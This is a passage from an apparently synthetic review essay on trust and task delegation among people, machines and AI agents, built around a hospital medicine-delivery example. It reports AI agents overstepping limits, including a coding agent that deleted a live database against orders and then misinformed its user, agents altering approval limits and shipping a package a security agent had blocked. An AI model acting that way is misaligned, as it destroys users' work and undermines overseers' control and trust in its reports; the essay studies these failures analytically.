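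Only the comparison between the informed and uninformed groups tests the effect of awareness. The difference between them was 0.8 percentage points, far from statistically significant, and their satisfaction and confidence were almost the same. This is evidence against the idea that people work better just because they know an AI has picked a task for them.

The result does not rule out a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −3 to +5 points. A five-point improvement would be worthwhile in a hospital that screens thousands of scans.

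Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gains to confidence, since people given delegated images felt more able to do the task and also did better. But they measured confidence after the participants had finished, and people who had just worked through 20 images that suited them may have felt confident because the task went well.

More importantly, knowing that an AI has delegated a task is not the same as knowing that one is trusted. The informed participants learned that the AI would either label an image or pass it on. Nobody told them that they were expected to do better than the AI, or that anyone would lose out because of their mistakes. An image classifier has nothing at stake, so by Mayer and colleagues' definition it did not trust them. In the terms of the promise experiments, the participants had promised nothing and had nobody to disappoint. Guilt aversion would therefore predict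 no difference between the groups, which is what Hemmer and colleagues found.

They also did not vary what participants knew about their responsibilities, since both groups knew they had to label every image. Their result weakens the claim that awareness of delegation matters, but it does not show whether people would respond to a machine that passes on the trust of a person with something to lose.

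### An experiment that would separate awareness from knowledge

A suitable experiment would vary the two kinds of knowledge independently. Participants could drive a simulated van on ten medicine deliveries, with a temperature reading in the corner of the screen and a button to contact the hospital. On one trip the temperature would rise. In every group, another participant would lose part of a bonus if the medicine arrived spoiled and the hospital had not been warned.

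Half the participants would learn that this person was counting on them, and the rest would not. Half of each group would also receive the rule that they must press the button within a minute if the temperature rises. The remaining participants would see the button, labelled "contact the hospital", but get no rule. Everyone would have the same workload, pay and authority, which avoids the difficulty with the bus drivers, and make the same trips, which avoids the difference in images between the AI's groups and the control group.

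The experimenters would record how carefully people drove and whether they reported the fault. Afterwards they would ask each person how much someone had been counting on them and what they had to do if the temperature rose. The answers would show whether the instructions had separately changed people's awareness of being relied on and their knowledge of what they had to do.

| Possible result | What it would mean for a model of delegation |
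|---|---|
| People with the rule report the fault, and awareness makes no difference to driving or reporting | The model needs the trustee's duties and can leave out awareness |
| Aware people drive more carefully but report no more often | Awareness increases effort but does not make up for a missing rule |
| Aware people report more often even without the rule | People can work out a duty from the fact that someone relies on them |
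| Awareness increases reporting only among people with the rule | Awareness motivates people to carry out duties they already know |

The experiment would need about 770 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 50% to 60%. It would need about four times as many to detect whether awareness affects people with the rule differently from people without it, if the two effects differed by ten percentage points. By comparison, Hemmer and colleagues had 196 participants in three groups.

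Two more groups could receive their trips from an AI dispatcher. Participants in one group would know that a person's bonus depended on the delivery. In the other, nobody would lose anything, as in the image experiment. If only the first group took more care than people who knew nothing about the dispatcher, they would be responding to the person who bears the loss, not to the machine that assigned the task.

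## People and machines handing tasks to each other

A person who hands a task to a machine may misjudge how well the machine will do it, or may judge that correctly but mean something different from what the machine's instructions cover. Defenders of the judgement view expect accurate trust to lead to good delegation, while defenders of the agreement view think both sides must also agree on what the task covers. The same dispute arises when a machine hands a task to a person, for example when a partly automated car returns control to its driver.

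### How well trust predicts delegation

People who trust a machine more are usually willing to leave more to it. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people in the United States about 100 tasks, including cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. They measured motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most strongly with how much people would delegate, and risk did not correlate significantly. On average, people did not want AI to do any of the 100 tasks entirely alone.

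But a single rating of trust leaves out part of what people consider. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people play a game with a simulated drone. Players could let the drone choose where to search, or give up points to steer it themselves. The drones differed in how capable they were and how much risk they took.

Half the players knew their partner was a robot. For this group, overall trust alone predicted decisions clearly less well than a model that also included how capable and how risk-seeking the drone seemed, and the player's own risk preference. Players who liked risk delegated more to a drone that seemed to take risks, while cautious players delegated less to such a drone. The other half of the players, who believed another person was choosing the drone's destination, reported more trust but did not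 delegate significantly more often.

This result supports Castelfranchi and Falcone's view of trust as a set of separate beliefs over the view of trust as a single probability. It doesn't yet support the agreement view, because the better model still describes only the trustor's mind.

Trust is also linked to how much people want current AI agents to do. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. Each person read nine scenarios from a set of 45, covering areas such as travel, money and mental health, and rated how much of the task the AI should do on a five-point scale. People wanted about half a point more automation for each extra point of trust in the agent. They chose full automation in 15% of answers and no automation in 16%. They wanted the most automation in travel and the least in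 mental health and emotional support.

People can trust a system highly and still want to check its work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* reports a study in which 56 people experienced with AI each inspected seven answers to questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and chose what they would do with a similar task: reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Yet when people gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they still chose to verify the output or reject the AI's help 79% of the time.

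Even at the highest trust rating on the scale, people chose to verify in 37 of 64 cases. This weakens a possible defence of the judgement view, that their trust was still below the level needed for full delegation. A measure of trust can therefore help predict whether someone will use a machine and still not show how much control they mean to keep. However, these were choices about a future task, and people might check less when checking takes real effort.

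### Trust carried over from a different task

People's trust in a system may predict whether they delegate to it and still be inaccurate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on how people form beliefs about an assistant that does several jobs. The 240 participants did ten rounds each of spotting grammar errors, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The assistant's answers were scripted to be correct 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. In each round, participants either gave their own answer or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

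People partly carried their estimates over from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, since an assistant's performance on one task is some evidence about its performance on another. In this experiment, though, that evidence was misleading, because people who had just seen the assistant do well with pictures next saw it do worse at either travel or grammar.

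People also learned slowly within each task. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 50% and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, one correct answer should raise her estimate by

(100 − 50) / (9 + 1) = 5 points

Participants moved only about half as far as the rule requires, which here would be about 2.6 points.

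Their odds of letting the assistant answer were about 21% higher when their estimate was 10 points higher and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher, in each case with the other held constant.

The hospital coordinator could make the same mistakes. If she has watched the vehicle deliver ordinary parcels for months, she may trust it too much with medicine at first, and then lower her trust too slowly after it spoils a dose. Taddeo's requirement that a track record concern the same kind of goal would protect her, but people don't seem to follow it without help.

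The experiment tested only the accuracy of trust, because delegating meant letting the assistant answer one question. The assistant could not do more than the person intended, so the two could not disagree about the terms of the delegation.

### Whether people hold back risky operations

An agent that can delete records gives people a stronger reason to keep some work for themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (*Delegating or Doing?*, 2026) looked for this caution in 73 students who managed posts and users on a website. One group used only the ordinary pages, another could use either the pages or an AI assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, which involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records.

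Students with the assistant did not avoid using it for deletions. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for reading records, compared with 0.35 for creating them and 0.25 for updating them, but these differences were not statistically significant. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in use, and some students hardly used the assistant even when told to prefer it. The group told to prefer it clicked much less than those without one (5.7 clicks per task against 10.0), but did not finish significantly faster.

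The result is weak evidence that people ignore risk. Dizon and colleagues call it inconclusive because the number of messages does not measure how carefully someone used the assistant. A misunderstood request also takes more messages than a clear one. The students had little to fear, because the researchers had told them to delete the records, which belonged to a test system.

Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews, confirmations and ways to undo an action into the assistant, instead of expecting users to carry out dangerous operations themselves. This is sensible even on weak evidence, since a confirmation usually takes a few seconds and a mistaken deletion may do much more harm than that delay.

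### Regret after an agent does what it was told

In *Assistant or Actor?*, people objected to an agent's action though many thought it had done the work well. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. They gave it five tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
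|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as coursework | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The paper calls this "delegation regret", which is regret over an action the user would not have authorised, even if the agent made no error.

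This description does not quite fit the email. The task was to write and send it, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to do so. The agent therefore stayed within its instructions, but the students had expected a chance to read the email first. The schedule is a clearer case of an agent doing more than people meant. The agent saved a file without telling the students, which surprised eight of them.

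The paper suggests that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people can see it. Irreversibility alone cannot explain this, because students least wanted the agent to ask first in the coursework check, which the researchers also classed as irreversible. In that task, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. Trust seems to depend on whether the agent takes the final step itself. The email also had the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain some of the loss of trust. No student tried a version with a preview, so whether one would have prevented the regret is untested.

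Even with these weaknesses, the email is a problem for the judgement view. The agent was able to send it and did, so a trustor who estimated only ability and willingness would have predicted success. She could also form a belief about whether the agent would show her the text first, but she would have to think of that before delegating.

People may not mention such a condition in advance. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they would want an AI to do a task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People who did not mention this kind of control may have wanted it too and taken it for granted, since the question did not ask about approval. If so, they, like the students, would have had an expectation that the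 agent's instructions did not contain.

### Plays that tell both sides what a command covers

A trustor can avoid some of these gaps by agreeing on standard tasks beforehand. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes Playbook, a system that applies the idea of a sports team's book of plays to supervising machines such as drones. A play is a short label for a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. In American football's "Hail Mary", for example, many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can choose their exact paths, but running with the ball would not count as a Hail Mary, even if it gained as much ground.

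The software stores each play as a hierarchy of tasks. A hospital's "cold delivery" play might divide into loading, driving and handing over the box, and driving might divide further into several permitted routes. The coordinator could call the play by name and leave the choice of route to the vehicle, or she could fix the route herself. More detail takes her longer but leaves less room for surprises. The play could contain these terms:

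| Part of the play | What the vehicle and the coordinator both have on record |
|---|---|
| Goal | A usable dose at the named clinic by the stated time |
| Permitted methods | Any smooth road that is open to the vehicle |
| Duties | Keep the box cold and report a cooling fault at once |
| Limits | Open the compartment only for clinic staff |
| When to ask | Before any change that would make the dose late |

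She would then only have to specify the clinic, the time and any exceptions. The reporting rule would be standard in every cold delivery. Similarly, an "email" play could require the agent to show the user the text before sending it, unless the user has turned that step off.

Miller argues that such a frame also makes trust more accurate. If the vehicle fails, the coordinator can compare its behaviour with the play and ask whether it received the command, whether both sides used the same terms, and whether it could do the task. The play also helps the coordinator decide what deserves her attention. Miller's example is an anaesthetist who supervises several people at once. She reviews their plans and gets periodic updates, but they interrupt her when something departs significantly from the plan.

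But no play can list everything. Football's rule books generally don't forbid guns on the field, because players already share the wider rules of their society. Miller calls these unstated rules and priorities the "backplane". Some machines have a simple version of it. For example, a drone may return to a set point if it loses its control signal, or warn the pilot when its fuel is low. Miller wants such rules to work with the plays, so that a pilot would get a warning before starting a play that would use too much fuel.

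The students' backplane included their wish to read the email, but the agent's did not. This describes the problem better than "a lack of trust" does, and it suggests a more specific remedy.

Playbook still depends on whoever writes the plays. Miller describes delegation as a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you". If the hospital leaves fault reporting out of the play, a vehicle that delivers spoiled medicine without a warning may have kept that contract. Miller would welcome a subordinate's warning about a faulty instruction, but does not consider giving one to be the subordinate's responsibility. The paper argues for plays but does not test whether people who use them judge more accurately how far to trust machines.

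### Agents that go beyond their authority

Miller also assumed that machines never deliberately mislead a supervisor about whether they are following instructions. He limited this assumption to machines of his own time, and it was safer for the drones of 2014 than for current AI agents, which sometimes act outside what their users have authorised. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without his permission. He also said that the agent had wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

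Such behaviour could come from ignorance of a limit or from disregard of it. Suppose the hospital has closed the harbour road to the vehicle, but the vehicle takes it anyway. There are at least three possible causes:

- The ban never reached the vehicle's software, so the vehicle had no information about it.
- The software contains the ban, but the map lists the road under another name, so the software does not apply the ban to it.
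- The software applies the ban to the right road, but gives a late delivery more weight than a breach of the ban.

Only the last case is disregard, in the limited sense that the system has the rule, connects it to the action and acts against it. The hospital should fix each case differently, by sending the missing ban, correcting the map, or making the ban a fixed limit that the route planner cannot break to save time.

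A report that an agent exceeded its scope rarely shows which of these causes was responsible. A tester could first check that the agent's instructions included the limit, then ask a fresh copy of the agent whether the action was allowed, and finally run the task again with the limit stated at the point where the agent crossed it. If the agent now keeps to the limit, it probably lacked the information or failed to apply it. If it classifies the action as forbidden but takes it anyway, disregard is more likely. The tester would need several runs to be confident.

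In experiments on dishonesty by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, clearer limits reduced cheating but usually did not end it, which suggests that both explanations can matter. The experiments used older models and do not show why newer agents exceed their authority.

If an agent does not know a limit or misapplies it, a clearer play may solve the problem. If it disregards limits it can state correctly, the trustor cannot rely much on its agreement to the play and needs restrictions that work independently of the agent.

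### When the machine has to judge the person

A machine that hands a task to a person needs some estimate of whether the person will do it. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust Its Human Teammates?*, call this "artificial trust" and base it on the machine's beliefs about whether the person can and will do the task. The machine cannot observe the person's ability, benevolence or integrity directly, so it must infer them from behaviour, such as how quickly he works or whether he responds to a request for help.

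In an online experiment to find signs of whether a person can be relied on, people worked with an artificial teammate in a simple grid world. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity were related to whether people could be relied on, but people's strategy in the game and their view of its costs and benefits mattered more. A machine could therefore mistake a sensible choice of strategy for unwillingness. If a player ignores a request because he is finishing a more valuable job, his refusal is weak evidence of how he would respond at another time.

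The machine's performance can also change how reliable the person is. In *Exploring the Effect of Automation Failure on the Human's Trustworthiness in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2023) had people move objects together with an automated partner in a simulation. When the partner failed, people trusted it less and became less trustworthy towards it. Any estimate of the person's trustworthiness that the machine made before its failure would then be too high.

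Artificial trust is the judgement view with the machine judging the person, and it also leaves out whether the trustee knows the task is theirs. Suppose the vehicle's cooling fails and the vehicle sends the coordinator a request to arrange a replacement. It may correctly estimate that she is able and willing to do so. But if the message goes to a screen she thinks another department monitors, she won't know that the task is now hers. The AI in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues did not have this problem, because the participants already knew they had to label every image they saw. A machine that delegates in ordinary work also has to find out whether the person has received and accepted the task.

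### What drivers know about their remaining duties

This problem has serious consequences in partly automated driving, because the car and the driver may exchange control at high speed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines several levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. The two levels can feel much the same to a passenger, although the driver's duties are very different.

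The names of driver-assistance systems can mislead drivers about what they still have to do. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other names in the survey. Respondents judged the systems by name alone, so the survey doesn't measure what owners know after months of use.

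A 2022 survey by the institute covered about 600 regular users of Level 2 systems. Of these, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users of all three systems still had a duty to supervise the car.

These figures are worrying, but they do not distinguish drivers who believe the car has taken over the duty to watch the road from drivers who know the duty is still theirs and feel safe neglecting it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask drivers what they must do as well as what they are comfortable doing. A clear explanation could help drivers who misunderstand their duty, but an alarm or a system that switches itself off for inattentive drivers would probably work better for those who knowingly neglect it.

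Even a driver who knows that she must take over needs time to do it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. When asked to resume control in a situation that was not urgent, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers took longer when they had been doing something else. Because they could choose when to take over, the longest times do not show how they would react in an emergency. Still, the results suggest that a car should not be designed as if the driver has control as soon as it sends the request.

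Cars with driver-monitoring cameras can collect some of the evidence that artificial trust requires, such as whether the driver's eyes are on the road. This is some evidence of her readiness, but it doesn't show whether she understands her duties. She may look ahead while assuming that the car will brake for a stopped lorry. A handover would be safer if the car specified what she must now do, such as steer, brake or only supervise, and kept control until she responded. If she did not respond in time, the car would need a fallback that did not depend on her, such as stopping where it was safe.

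## AI agents handing tasks to other AI agents

A job that passes from one AI agent to another, and then to a third, has a handover to get right at every step, whereas a partly automated car returning control to its driver has only one. The person who bears the loss may see only the first handover. Defenders of the agreement view expect these agents to do better if each is given its duties and accepts them. Others think that reputation, limits on permissions and checks on the results are enough, and would avoid the effort of negotiating with every trustee.

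### Where a duty can drop out of a chain

Suppose the hospital coordinator no longer deals with the vehicle herself. She tells the hospital's AI assistant to get a usable dose to the clinic by three and to make sure she hears about any cooling fault at once. The assistant passes the job to the delivery company's dispatch agent, which passes it to the agent that runs the vehicle. If each agent reports only to whoever gave it the job, a warning from the vehicle's agent has to go back through all three handovers to reach her.

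| Step | How the duty to report can get lost |
|---|---|
| Coordinator to assistant | She says "the usual cold delivery", and the assistant has no record of what that includes |
| Assistant to dispatcher | The assistant shortens the job to "cold box, this clinic, by three" |
| Dispatcher to vehicle | The dispatcher's order form has a field for logging faults but none for reporting them |
| Vehicle to dispatcher | The vehicle sends a warning, but the dispatcher has no instruction to forward it |
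| Dispatcher to assistant | The dispatcher's summary gives the arrival time and leaves out the fault |
| Assistant to coordinator | The assistant saves the warning for its end-of-day report |

In the earlier calculation, delegating was worthwhile only if the coordinator was at least 75% sure that the vehicle had the reporting rule. Here she must be at least 75% sure that a warning will reach her in time. If each of the six steps independently works 95% of the time, the chance that all six work is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so she should keep the task. If the instruction includes her own number and the vehicle calls her directly, only four steps remain and the chance rises to about 81%, so she should delegate.

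### What goes wrong in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines records of seven systems in which several language models work together, and sorts their failures into 14 types. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the number of records as 1,642. Problems in system design, including the tasks and roles given to each agent, account for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and poor checking of results for 23.5%.

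The 44.2% also includes agents that repeat steps, lose the conversation history or don't realise when to stop, so it isn't the share of failures due to unclear responsibilities. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents ignored the task's instructions in 11.8% of cases, stepped outside their role in 1.5%, and went ahead without asking about something unclear in 6.8%. The paper presents these as results from its own runs, but its total for misalignment is also exactly 32.3%, so the figures probably come from Cemri and colleagues' data. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages differ between versions of their study. With those reservations, unclear or disobeyed tasks and roles account for about 20% of the failures.

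Even this figure doesn't measure how often duties aren't passed on, because an agent can disobey only the instructions it has received. If nobody gave the vehicle the reporting rule, comparing its behaviour with its instructions would show no violation.

Clearer roles may not be enough on their own. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of the study tried better role definitions and better coordination, and neither was enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't be enough either, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad.

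A later study used more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, analysed more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, such as legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation, had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. Several of the failures they found could also occur in the medicine chain:

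- Agents that passed on part of a task frequently changed its limits. They dropped, narrowed or widened price ceilings and requirements for approval.
- Final records lost the connection to the instruction that had authorised an action.
- An agent responsible for security marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The warning had no power to stop the release.
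- An agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with typed commands. It was wrong about its own ability.

The changes to approval requirements are the closest evidence that a reporting duty could get lost, since approval and reporting duties both require an agent to contact someone. The security agent's case is a different problem, because that agent knew its duty and gave the warning, but the agent with the authority to act ignored the warning.

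Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent, on its own initiative, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did this only when the rules of the interaction required it, which is a reason to build checks into the handover. However, the study shows which failures occur, not how often, and AI agents did much of the initial sorting.

### Briefing a subagent

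Developers have also found that a short instruction is often not enough. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents. Early errors included starting 50 subagents for a simple query and searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task.

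According to a summary by the software company ZenML, subagents without detailed task descriptions repeated each other's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Early versions let the lead agent give instructions of only a few words.

This is a developer's report on its own product, and it does not include a controlled comparison of short and detailed briefings. It supports telling the trustee more, but provides no evidence for asking the trustee to accept the task, because the subagents it describes receive a briefing and start work. None of the briefing's four parts is specifically for a duty to report trouble. A hospital's assistant could fill in all four for a medicine delivery and still omit the duty to report cooling faults, although it could include this in the output format.

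Information can also get lost when a subagent reports back. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that the main agent needs. This keeps irrelevant text away from the main agent, but the subagent can select the right details only if it has been told what matters. If the dispatcher treats the arrival time as the only relevant fact, its summary will omit the fault.

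### Reputation, credentials and graduated authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to manage these chains. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. Such delegation requires clear roles and boundaries, a clear statement of the trustor's intent, and ways for the parties to establish trust.

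Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the trustor's degree of belief that the trustee can do the task within the stated limits and in line with the trustor's unstated intent. The trustor bases this belief partly on reputation, a public record of what the trustee has done. An agent could easily inflate a simple success rate by accepting only undemanding jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest a set of signed credentials from other agents, each for a particular skill. A delivery vehicle might have one credential for punctuality and another for cold storage.

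Under a proposed scheme called graduated authority, an agent's reputation would determine how much it may do. An agent with a weak reputation would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation score dropped suddenly, the system would withdraw its permissions along the whole delegation chain. An agent that passes on part of its task would pass on only the permissions that part requires.

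Narrowing permissions in this way is usually safe, because a vehicle that can't open the hospital's patient records can't leak them. But if each agent also passes on only the duties it considers necessary, the reporting rule may disappear before the job reaches the vehicle. The system therefore has to let permissions shrink along the chain while making sure that every duty reaches the vehicle in full.

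Credentials also depend on what their issuers evaluate. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, agents for a client and a vendor filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of a service failure. A credential based on the outcome alone would have recorded a success. Tomašev and colleagues would partly address this by also rating how an agent works, including whether it follows safety rules.

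Reputation can still help a trustor choose between candidates. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, sorts requests into 30 types and sends each one to the model that people have most often preferred for that type. If people often rated two models' answers equally good, the system takes extra care, for example by asking a question or adding a second model as an auditor. Gu found that knowing a request's type improved predictions of which model people would prefer. The test involved no actual delegation, and the chosen model has no chance to accept or decline its duties.

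In *The triad of identity, trust and responsibility in multi-agent systems*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) combine reputation and direct experience with a sense of identity, which makes an agent count other agents' welfare as partly its own. They simulated agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. They report that identity and trust together can encourage responsible behaviour and sustain cooperation. The result has little bearing on the reporting rule, because cooperation in the game is a fixed move and agents do not have to find out what their duties are.

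### What the proposal asks of the trustee

As well as relying on reputation, Tomašev and colleagues want a trustee to examine each request, ask for clarification when it needs more context, and reject requests it should not carry out. They worry about what management researchers call a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions someone follows without thinking. In a chain of agents, each one could pass on a small misunderstanding because nothing in the request looks forbidden. Language models may also tend not to challenge an instruction because their training favours agreement and obedience.

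A trustee that passes on work remains accountable for all of it. If the vehicle fails, the hospital claims against the dispatcher, which can then seek compensation from the vehicle's operator. The dispatcher monitors the vehicle and sends the assistant a signed report, and the assistant has to judge how well the dispatcher monitors. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

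A firebreak would give the delivery company a strong reason to make sure the vehicle has the reporting rule, but compensation after a failure would come too late for the patient.

The proposal combines elements of all four views: estimates of trust, checks of an agent's current state, negotiated contracts, and limits with records. It contains no experiments, so it leaves open whether agents would recognise an ambiguous request, whether signed credentials would predict good conduct on unfamiliar tasks, and how much effort the negotiation and checking would take. Tomašev and colleagues expect that this effort would not be worthwhile for simple, low-risk tasks.

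### Rejecting a task or asking for input

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents from different developers, already gives a trustee some ways to respond. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The trustor sees a card describing what the agent can do, and then a task with an identifier and a series of states. The trustor does not see the agent's tools, memory or plan, so it could not look up whether the vehicle has the reporting rule.

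Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, defines most of the states. A task is "submitted" once the other agent has acknowledged it, and then "working". It can end as completed, failed or cancelled. It can also pause as "input required" until the agent receives the information it needs. According to another article from the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 also includes "rejected" and a state for a task that needs authorisation.

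The vehicle's agent could reject a medicine delivery because the vehicle has no working temperature sensor, or accept the job but pause to ask whom to call about a fault. Both responses depend on the agent noticing that something is missing. If the dispatcher's order looks complete, the agent has no reason to ask.

None of these states means the trustee has agreed to particular duties. An acknowledgement confirms only that the request arrived, and "working" shows that the agent has started, not which terms it is following. Tomašev and colleagues also object that A2A has no structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability beforehand, and that a trustor can accept "completed" without verifying it.

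One proposal is to add a field in which the trustor specifies the evidence it will require. Before accepting a task, the trustee would have to check that it can produce this evidence, and decline if it can't. For the medicine delivery, the evidence could include a test warning that reaches the coordinator before departure. A vehicle without the reporting rule couldn't produce this evidence and would have to decline the job.

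### A commitment at every handover

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, have built and tested a system that makes responsibilities explicit. It applies the idea of a social commitment to teams of language models that have no central manager. When agent i delegates to agent j, the system creates a record:

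C = ⟨d, s, ρ⟩

Here d describes the task, s is the current state of the commitment, and ρ lists what each party is responsible for in that state. The description specifies both agents, the outcome, the trustee's role, the condition that starts the work, the test for completion, the scope and permissions, the budget, and the timing. It also has a version number, so the two agents cannot accept different terms by mistake.

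Suppose the dispatcher is the trustor and the vehicle is the trustee. The commitment can be in any of nine states:

| State | What has happened | Who is responsible for what |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The dispatcher has proposed the delivery | The dispatcher manages the request, and the vehicle owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The vehicle has accepted this version of the terms | The vehicle must deliver once the starting condition holds and must report important changes; the dispatcher must monitor and step in if necessary |
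| Detached | The box is loaded, so the starting condition holds | The vehicle's duty to deliver is now active |
| Executing | The vehicle has reported that it is on its way | Both keep the same responsibilities |
| Discharged | The dispatcher has verified the evidence of a usable dose | Neither owes anything more under this commitment |
| Violated | The dispatcher has verified a missed outcome or a broken limit | The dispatcher closes the commitment and may find a replacement |
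| Cancelled | The dispatcher has ended the job before verified completion | The vehicle's duty ends |
| Released | The dispatcher has freed the vehicle without recording a violation | The vehicle's duty ends |
| Expired | The deadline has passed with the matter unresolved | The duty lapses, but the record remains |

The two agents can negotiate the terms while the commitment is in the requested state. After that, a change takes effect only if both agree to a new version. The system also restricts each agent's actions. For example, the vehicle may not start work on a request it has not accepted, and neither agent can reopen a discharged commitment.

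If the vehicle passes part of the work to another agent, it becomes the trustor in a new commitment but keeps its original duty to the dispatcher. The dispatcher likewise still owes the assistant a usable dose. If the cooling fails, the vehicle must tell the dispatcher, which must try to rescue the delivery, perhaps by sending a second vehicle. The dispatcher must also tell the assistant, because a fault that threatens the dose is an important change under its commitment to the assistant too.

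This general duty to report important changes is better than an agreement that covers only the duties someone thought of. Even if nobody mentions cooling faults, the vehicle has to report anything that threatens the agreed outcome. This works only if the agreed outcome is delivering a usable dose, rather than just getting a box to the clinic by three o'clock.

The parties at each handover negotiate their own terms, so every commitment in the chain can be valid even if the last one omits something the coordinator asked for. *Maat* describes a separate program that could catch such omissions by comparing the output at each handover with the original requirements and checking that required fields are present. If "whom to call about a cooling fault" were a required field, the program could stop the dispatcher's incomplete order before it reached the vehicle. The check does not depend on the vehicle's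 acceptance, but someone has to make the field required.

### Results with and without explicit responsibilities

Nguyen and colleagues tested their mechanism with teams of 16 agents. In two of the four sets of tasks, they divided the tools among the agents at random so that no agent could finish alone. They compared the mechanism with ten other ways of coordinating agents, including debate, fixed roles and learned workflows. All the methods used the same tasks, tools, permissions and computing budgets.

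On Claw-Eval, a set of office and service tasks with deliberate failures, the mechanism scored 72.8 out of 100 when the agents ran on GPT-5.4. The best alternative, AgentVerse, scored 66.5. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. On a second set of workplace tasks, the mechanism beat the best alternative by 7.5 points with GPT-5.4 and by 1.9 with Qwen3-4B.

The mechanism made little difference on programming problems that an agent could solve alone. On competition mathematics, which also requires no shared tools, it tied for first place when the agents used GPT-5.4 but led by 13.3 points when they used Qwen3-4B. Clear responsibility for other agents' work can hardly explain a lead that large on such problems, so the mechanism may also help smaller models in some other way.

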